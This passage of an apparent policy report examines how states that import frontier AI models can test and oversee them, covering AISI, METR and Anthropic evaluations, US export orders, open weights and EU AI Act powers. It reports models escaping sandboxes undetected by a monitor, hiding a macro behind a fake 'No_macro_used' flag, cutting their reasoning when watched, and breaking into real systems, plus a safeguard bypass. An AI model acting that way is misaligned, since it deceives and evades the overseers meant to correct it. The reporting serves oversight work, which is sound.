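Removing the safeguards helps to show whether a model's restraint comes from the model itself or from the safeguards around it. UK AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach. With the developer's safeguards off, Mythos 5.2 still refused in 64 per cent of runs, so those refusals came from the model itself. When it did try, it escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of attempts (about 16 per cent of all runs), compared with fewer than 15 per cent of attempts for earlier models. The monitor checked only the models' actions, not their reasoning.

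A model's internal activity can reveal a motive that its written reasoning omits. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, describes a case from Anthropic's report on that model. The model was told to finish a task without macros, but it used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true, which had no function in the program. Its written reasoning looked innocent, but Anthropic's tool for turning internal activity into text produced the phrase "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Such readouts are interpretations and can be wrong. An importer can do this kind of work without the developer's help, at least on open-weight models.

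Training records can change how to interpret the results of every test above them in the table. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks good to a grader, the model may learn to write reassuring reasoning. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had exposed models' reasoning to this kind of pressure and had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. An outsider with only the finished model would have been very unlikely to discover either practice.

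Evaluators can use logs to answer the most practical question, what the model has already done, but logs are hard to search, even for their owner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during hacking tests, and found three break-ins to real systems. It missed a fourth, which was discovered only when staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further cases as serious. METR's request from outside the company had helped reveal the missed case, but METR could not have run the search alone.

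### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's whole argument about misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, bases that argument on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to do harm unnoticed, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's attention. The report also lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. The company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to the incidents in the company's hacking tests.

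In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They had only the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed passages, but did neither. The small changes METR made after the company's comments did not affect the conclusions.

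METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. It agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

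METR's reasons should matter more to an importer than its verdict. METR accepted a conclusion about alignment largely because of an argument about capability, which is what outsiders are best able to check. That argument weakens as models improve, and Anthropic released a stronger model within a month of the review. A ministry with only the public version would also have had a more favorable view of the monitoring than METR did.

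METR has since gained much more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis. In November, METR used extensive private data to examine another part of the August report, on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

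METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers could therefore check less of the work. An importing state that relies on such a review is trusting METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is probably an improvement, but the state has still not reached its own judgement.

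A lack of reliable methods may be a deeper problem than a lack of access. Drawing on experience of METR's investigations, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. She finds companies' safety claims too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and wants investigators to publish enough evidence for other scientists to draw their own conclusions. If she is right, even an importer with every kind of access in the table would have no standard test to apply and would have to do research.

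### What an importer can check at home

An importer could reply that it doesn't need to know whether a system is aligned in general. A hospital in Nairobi wants to know whether its triage software invents symptoms in Kiswahili, passes on patients' records or ignores a nurse's correction. These questions are much narrower, and the hospital is better placed to answer them than a laboratory in San Francisco.

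Some testing of this kind already exists. UK AISI's RealityTest, released in June 2026, checks in five languages whether a model admits to being an AI when asked, using questions modelled on those of real users. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and NCSC, 2026) describes the British government's trials of frontier models in its own cyber defence. Local records are useful because a test built from a hospital's real conversations should be harder for a model to recognise as a test than an invented one. The importer may need the patients' permission to use these records, but it doesn't need the developer's.

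Monitoring after release can reveal more than testing because it observes real use, which a test can only imitate. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring exhaust on the road. If a health ministry reviews 10,000 randomly chosen triage conversations and finds no serious failure, the rate of serious failures in that service is probably below 0.03 per cent. This holds only if the reviewers would recognise a failure and the supplier has not changed the model in the meantime. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats monitoring and incident investigation as separate jobs from auditing a model before release. An importer can do much of the monitoring and investigation with its own logs.

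Monitoring a deployed system provides useful evidence of how it has behaved with particular users over a particular period. It works best for mistakes that are frequent, visible and reversible. The logs may contain no sign of a rare and disastrous action before it happens, so the state also has to limit what the model can do without human approval.

Customers often see only a model's actions and answers, which puts them in much the same position as the monitor that missed Mythos 5.2's escapes. Observing a model in real use doesn't entirely solve the problem of awareness either, since OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many of the techniques are new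 and their limits are poorly understood.

Local monitoring also covers only local systems. In its August report, Anthropic judged that misalignment was more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company, where models help build their successors, than through customers' use. A model could behave well in every hospital in Kenya while sabotaging safety research at its developer. Kenya's monitoring would miss the sabotage because the evidence would be in the developer's logs, but the country would still be exposed to the consequences.

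## Who controls an importer's access to a model?

An importer has to ask the developer if it wants to learn more about a closed model than it can from its own logs. Even if the developer agrees, the developer's government may object. The US government intervened twice in 2026, first against every foreign user of two Anthropic models and then against Britain's institute specifically.

### Access by agreement

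Developers give government testers early access under voluntary agreements, often memoranda of understanding. These record what each side intends to do, and courts don't usually enforce them. The AI Security Institute in London offers its recruits "priority access to top models", but this depends on the companies' goodwill.

The terms of access are clearest in the companies' dealings with their own government. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and the companies may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024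 and that the parties have since renegotiated them. Anthropic went further in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), promising American agencies early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the government's testers, significant computing power, and quick notice of serious weaknesses.

Britain has had some access before release. In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, UK AISI, American agencies and private firms together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The European Union has had less access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated for months before it began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after that model's release. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* records that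 Anthropic had a newer version by then, which ENISA did not get.

| Tester | What Anthropic provides | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| American agencies | Early models and safeguards, with staff and computing power | Anthropic, though Washington has ways to press it |
| UK AISI | Most models before release, but not Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic or Washington |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, three months after release | Anthropic or Washington |
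| A foreign customer | The finished product | Anthropic or Washington |

UK AISI's agreements evidently allow it to publish unfavorable findings, since its study of cheating named the OpenAI and Anthropic models that had cheated. But in the same study it lacked full access to the reasoning of two OpenAI models, so the agreements don't guarantee it the material it needs.

If a developer refuses access, the institute has no remedy. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the British government said only that UK AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic". The government had good reason to be polite, because a public quarrel might have led Anthropic to withhold the next model too. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded more harshly that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth".

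Any agreement that Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Canada or India makes with an American developer will have the same weakness. The US government could also block the early access that the company promised.

### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for using AI in cyber defence. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. With immediate effect, the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

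Anthropic said that evening that the letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* also mentions warnings from other companies.

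The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), sets out the letter's two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the second ground had a factual basis, given reports of the models' hacking ability, but it knows of no precedent for a licence covering every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. The department had also never treated remote use of a model as an export, and Congress is still considering a bill to give it that power. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. An American customer with staff in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

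On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence for Mythos 5, together with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. In practice the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had weighed the risk of the models ending up in the wrong hands and found the safeguards adequate. It also reports that some allies' cyber defences had suffered from the loss. Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days, until Anthropic restored it worldwide on 1 July, the day after the department lifted the controls. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government. UK AISI was running Mythos 5 by 25 July.

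As conditions of the restoration, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company did not meet its commitments, DW reported.

Anthropic still disputes that the danger was real. It says that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the order kept almost nothing from foreign attackers. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but anyone with the Amazon report could easily check its claim by repeating the test on an open model.

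The order would have halted any test a foreign institute was running on either model. It also made earlier results out of date, because Anthropic trained a new filter to satisfy the government. The filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time and also stops more harmless requests than before. The findings UK AISI and others had made about Fable 5's safeguards only weeks earlier therefore described a somewhat different product from the one on sale in July. Foreign governments that used the models had no better protection than anyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that users in allied countries had neither warning nor a contractual remedy.

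### The request of September

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic gave no public reason. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that people in Britain had begun to fear that only Washington would review frontier AI.

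A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to be sure American systems were secure before partners received them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official said the White House expected to test them first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

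The claim about every new model is hard to reconcile with the case of GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI tested Astra before OpenAI released it, at about the time Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. American agencies may have finished with Astra by then, or the policy may have been newer and looser than the official suggested. The US government had made a request instead of publishing a rule, so outsiders had no text to check.

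The effect depended on how each developer sold its model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the Politico story. Once models like these are on sale, UK AISI can at least pay to use them with the safeguards on. It couldn't do that with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

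On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and that UK AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (summarised in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The president's representatives, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). But later events support the Telegraph's report. In November UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and it has also examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

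Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 40 days from the launch. The reversal gives Britain no right to access. Developers may share models with UK AISI without annoying the White House, but the White House can change its mind again as informally as before. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects it to. He wrote in September that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". The November tests are evidence against the bleakest version of that forecast, though two models are a small sample.

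### Washington's reasons

The American government has a serious argument for getting access first. A model that finds unknown flaws in software will find them in the software that American agencies, banks and hospitals use. If those organisations have the model a few weeks before anyone else, they can fix some of the flaws before attackers learn of them. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up the review process, also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

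Theft is also a worry, because every organisation that holds a model with its safeguards off is another place from which a hostile state could steal and misuse it. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that even the developers lack the security to stop such a state from stealing their models. UK AISI was also poorly placed to claim that it could keep models safe, since it had disclosed only weeks earlier that agents in its lab had attacked outsiders. American companies had suffered similar accidents, so the disclosure is at most a reason for caution with all testers.

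These arguments are stronger for delaying foreign customers than for delaying a foreign safety institute. A British test doesn't put the model on sale in Britain, and it may reveal weaknesses that American reviewers missed. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the September request left the better-equipped reviewer with less time, which also made American users less safe. The White House could have addressed most of its concerns by letting UK AISI start at the same time as the American reviewers, under the same security rules.

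### Who sees a model first

The executive order, number 14409, appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It describes a sequence:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the federal government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner.
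3. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners who get the model next.
4. The developer releases the model more widely.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to require a licence, but that disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI complied and called the arrangement a short-term step. By July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) described the administration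 as dictating which companies could use new models. The White House calls all this voluntary, and in law it mostly is, but a developer that refuses has to consider that the Commerce Department might impose a licence requirement on it, as it did on Anthropic in June.

Officials had until 1 August to turn the order into a working framework. They showed a draft to the companies on 4 August and, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune, had no plans to publish it. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) gives some details from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees may use it, and detailed logs are required.

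An importing state would want to know how to become a trusted partner. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists criticizes the lack of public criteria for this. It also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models cross it. The order mentions partners in connection with American critical infrastructure and has no provision for allied governments.

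Suppose a developer uses the full 30 days, then gives the model to trusted partners and puts it on sale two weeks later. An institute that counts as a trusted partner has two weeks to test the model before its release, less than half the time the Americans had. Other institutes get access on the same day as the public, with the safeguards on. Two weeks may be enough for a hacking test if the test network is ready, but investigating a model's alignment can take much longer.

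The importer can't count on seeing the American results either. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and provides for nondisclosure terms on the models. The benchmark measures only hacking, so the results wouldn't cover biological weapons or alignment even if officials shared them freely.

### Open weights

None of this applies once a developer has published a model's weights. An importer with a copy can test the model whenever it likes and publish the results. Exporting states benefit in the same way. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

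The drawback of open models is that they lag behind closed ones. UK AISI estimates the gap at four to seven months, based on matching each open model to a closed one with similar hacking scores and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and about as well on simulated networks as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The institute gives the network results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models have been catching up. CAISI looked at a wider range of abilities and judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a gap of about six months.

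Both comparisons are with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest increases in hacking ability that UK AISI has seen. The institute does not claim that open models will repeat those increases on the same schedule. Kimi K3, released in July, was still well short of the best closed models.

Running the largest open models takes a lot of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 2.8 terabytes when stored at one byte each. That takes about 20 of Nvidia's H200 processors, which have 141 gigabytes apiece. Storing the parameters at two bytes each takes 40 processors, and at half a byte only ten, though compressing a model that far can change how it behaves. The text the model is processing also takes up memory. The 32 rented processors in the budget for a small national team could hold the one-byte version with memory left over,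 for about $2,300 a day. American companies design most such processors and the US government controls their export, so a state that wants its own may still need American permission to buy them.

Neither the United States nor China can recall an open model that someone has already downloaded, but either could block future releases. Washington has so far not restricted open models. Its framework excludes them, probably to help American companies compete with China, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). It could still tell American developers not to publish weights, or press allies to avoid Chinese models. Beijing could do more damage to importers by ordering its companies to keep their best models closed, because most of the leading open models are Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights are more capable and more politically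 exposed than people assume.

Importers may themselves want to restrict open release. UK AISI warns that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous hacking skills creates a permanent risk, because anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can withdraw the copies. The same properties let a foreign ministry test the model without asking permission, so a government that campaigns against open release on safety grounds risks losing its most reliable form of access.

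If developers stopped releasing open models tomorrow, an importer could keep testing the copies it has, but it would soon learn little from them about current risks. An open model that now matches closed models from four to seven months ago will, in a year, match closed models that are 16 to 19 months old.

Even a current open model is weak evidence about a closed one. The closed model's developer used different data and training methods, and its safeguards run on the company's own servers, so testing an open model does not test them. Behaviour is especially hard to infer from another model. In UK AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 acted against real targets far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although both are closed American models and worked on the same test networks. Testing a Chinese open model would not have predicted how either behaved.

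If an open model passes a capability test, that suggests the best closed models would too, but its failure doesn't show that they would fail. For example, if an open model can break into a simulated hospital network, a health ministry should assume that the best closed models can too, and fix the network. Open models are also the best material a new institute has for training its staff. Before a developer offers them a closed model, staff can practise reading an open model's internal activity and check their test scores against the ones UK AISI and CAISI have published for the same weights.

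## Can law give an importer the right to test a model and to act on the result?

Britain's institute could lose its early access to American models because it had no legal right to it. The European Union has given itself such a right through its AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, test it, order the developer to reduce a risk and take the model off the European market. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, does most of this work.

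### What the Commission can demand

Any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how it made and tested the model. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Their developers must test them (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A model is put in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, unless its developer can show that it doesn't belong there. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the EU's rules also cover models well below the frontier. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

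| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | To check whether a developer is complying |
| 92 | Test the model, or appoint outside experts to test it | When the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary; an order to reduce a risk must follow a test that raised serious concern |
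| 101 | Fine the developer | After a deliberate or negligent breach, including a refusal to give access |

The European Commission's *Article 91* lets officials ask for the methods and results behind a developer's summary of its own tests. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can then test the model itself. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission a formal alert, so the office doesn't have to wait for an accident.

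The Act mentions access through interfaces and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which fills in the details, also lets the Commission ask for the weights, access to the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the testers' work, so that the company cannot study the test questions and train the next model on them. METR needed Anthropic's agreement to get something close to employee access, which the Commission can require.

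Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission has to weigh the expert's independence, including any contract with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically exclude the expert, which helps because the people with the most practice at testing frontier models often gained it by working with the companies that make them.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of €600 million. Fines are slow because the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market sooner, on first evidence of a breach, while it investigates.

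On paper, then, the EU meets most of the conditions of evaluative independence. It is weakest on freedom to publish, because the Commission must protect business secrets in its enforcement proceedings. Other importers may learn that the Commission ordered a change but not what its testers saw.

The EU's right to test also depends on the developer's decision to sell in Europe. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 outside the Act by offering it only to American organisations. If Washington repeated its June order, a developer could not obey both the US and the EU. The Commission could fine the company or ban the model, but neither penalty would give European testers access to it.

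### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports more than thirty recipients. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

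The harder case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into outside organisations during tests. The Commission is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). They had handed over some documents voluntarily. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) repeats Euronews' report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has said the requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

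Lawyers doubt that the Act covers what happened. Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* reproduces the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model that escapes from a laboratory test may fall under that exception. The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale. That argument is stronger for a model already on sale in Europe than for one that nobody outside the company has used. If the lawyers are right, the EU can test a model only once it is on the market, after the time when a test would be most useful.

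On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But by early December, the only uses of these powers it had made public were requests for information. It had not announced a forced test, a recall or a fine.

Staffing may be one reason for caution. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, almost one and a half times the size of the hypothetical national team of 25, which had no law to enforce. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism inside Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The EU has unusually strong rights of access, but it could easily lack the people to use them on more than a few models.

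### South Korea, Japan and the other middle powers

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models, measured by the computing used in training, must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, inspect the company's premises, and order the company to stop or correct the violation. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea so that the ministry has someone to serve the order on.

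Korea has no equivalent of the EU's Article 92, however. Its officials can inspect a company's records but have no express right to run their own tests on its model. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a company that spends billions on training. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Korea's law is hard to classify because Article 30 is binding but only requires companies to make an effort to have high-impact AI verified and certified before they offer it. A company that tries and fails has arguably complied. Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 as a binding evaluation duty that reaches the company that built the model, but they write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty. The abstract is the better guide to what Korea can compel.

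Japan chose a softer approach in its AI Promotion Act of 2025, which lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the Act contains no fines and no right of access to models. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies nevertheless understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert's example was telecommunications, where guidance on national security kept out a supplier without naming it. Such pressure works on firms that expect to deal with Japanese ministries for decades, but it is less likely to work on a developer in San Francisco that sells to Japan through a cloud company.

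Schwab and colleagues found little binding law elsewhere in their twenty jurisdictions. Six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are in binding law, and two of those either impose no test on anyone outside government or require only an audit of AI used by Brazilian courts. Most of the other 130 are guidance or strategy. Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills that would bind developers, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form because universities, companies and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings.

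Duties to disclose are just as weak. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing systemic risk require anyone to send the result to a named authority, and 65 per cent expressly do not. A developer that finds a serious danger can therefore keep it to itself without breaking those rules. The provisions on testing rarely define what counts as a failure. Only two of the 136 mention trials with volunteers, known as human uplift studies.

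The survey could understate importers' powers for two reasons. It left out defence and national security law, under which a government might hold unpublished powers to inspect a model. It also recorded only what legal texts require, so it would miss a regulator that gets companies to comply informally, as Japan's may. But other importers gain little from an informal or secret power, because they cannot see the results or copy the rule.

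### Source code and trade agreements

A government that wants to pass its own version of Article 92 may already have promised in a trade agreement not to. Since the 2010s, software exporters have sought clauses in these agreements that stop governments from demanding source code, the human-readable instructions of a program. They feared that officials would pass the code to local competitors.

The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) has one of the broadest source-code clauses. Under Article 19.16, none of the three governments may require access to the source code of another member's software, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, selling or using it. The 2019 digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan has a similar clause. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, has a narrower one, which covers mass-market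 software but not software for critical infrastructure. The United States is not a member of the CPTPP, so American developers cannot count on its protection.

The clauses leave room for some tests. Suppose Canada wanted its safety institute to examine American models:

- A law that made every developer hand over its code before selling a model would probably break the USMCA.
- An order to hand over code after a particular incident would probably be lawful. The agreement lets a regulator demand source code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, as long as it protects the code from disclosure.
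- A right to query the model with its safeguards off would not touch the clause at all, because the testers would see only answers.

It is less clear whether the clause covers weights, because nobody writes them as source code. A developer could still argue that they express an algorithm, and a government could reply that the clause protects only algorithms expressed in source code. The government seems to have the stronger argument, but a trade panel might disagree. Countries can also invoke general exceptions for health and national security, though they may have to defend doing so in a dispute.

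These clauses therefore seriously hinder routine inspection of a model's code before release, but only slightly hinder most of the tests that importers now run. They don't apply to government purchasing, so a ministry can still require access to code in a contract. The EU has accepted source-code clauses with partners such as Japan and Britain, but it has not accepted one in a trade agreement with the United States, where most of the developers it wants to inspect are based.

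### What an importer can do with a bad result

If a test reveals a problem and the developer won't change the model, the importer can refuse the model, limit its uses, set conditions as a customer, warn the public, or strengthen its own defences. The appropriate response depends on the problem.

Any state can try to refuse a hosted model by ordering the company to stop serving its residents and telling app stores to remove the product. The company will offer a better model in response only if it wants to keep that state's market. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT, then brought it back four weeks later with new privacy controls. When the authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a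 block, but DeepSeek's weights remained free to download.

A ban protects residents from a product that misleads them or leaks their data, but it does much less about a dangerous capability. If a model can break into hospital computer systems, Portugal gains little by banning it, because the attacker may be in another country. The ban may even leave Portugal worse off, since its own security teams could have used the model to find the hospitals' weaknesses first.

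Limiting a model's uses is often a better answer to doubts about its behaviour. A government might let officials draft letters with a model but require human approval before it changes patient records or operates a power station's controls. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025 but left private citizens free to use them. In New South Wales, state agencies must follow an assessment framework that covers whether an AI system resists being shut down or shows signs of deception. A country can impose limits like these whatever the size of its market, but it needs inspectors who can tell which model is inside a supplier's product.

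A state can also require suppliers, as a condition of purchase, to fix the version of the model, give notice before replacing it, keep logs and allow tests. Japan's purchasing rules put such conditions into check sheets that suppliers must complete. Large buyers can ask for more than small ones, which may have little influence over OpenAI. But many ministries buy from a local software firm, which needs the contract and can switch to another model if the first one fails.

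Publishing a warning costs almost nothing and works in a country of any size if people trust the institute that issues it. The warning must be specific enough to act on without becoming a guide for attackers. A legal right of access helps because the institute can publish without worrying that it will lose access for its next test.

Hardening means making the state's own systems difficult to attack by installing security updates faster, separating networks, keeping backups offline and watching for intruders at night. It is the only response on this list that protects against models the importer has never tested, and it needs nobody else's consent. Virkkunen argued for haste in July when she presented the EU's action plan on cybersecurity and AI. She said that advanced AI can produce a working attack in minutes or hours, while a major software flaw can sell for over €1 million on the grey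 market (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*). The cost of hardening falls heavily on poor states, but it depends on how many old systems a country has, not on how much its people spend on AI.

Market size therefore matters most when an importer wants the developer to change the model. Even the EU may get less than it hopes. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether other countries benefit from its rules. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the extra documents, at little cost. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a developer that follows the code protects customers everywhere. Both can be true, since Kenya may benefit from a safeguard that the EU required without ever seeing the evidence that it works.

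### Leicht's case for preparing instead

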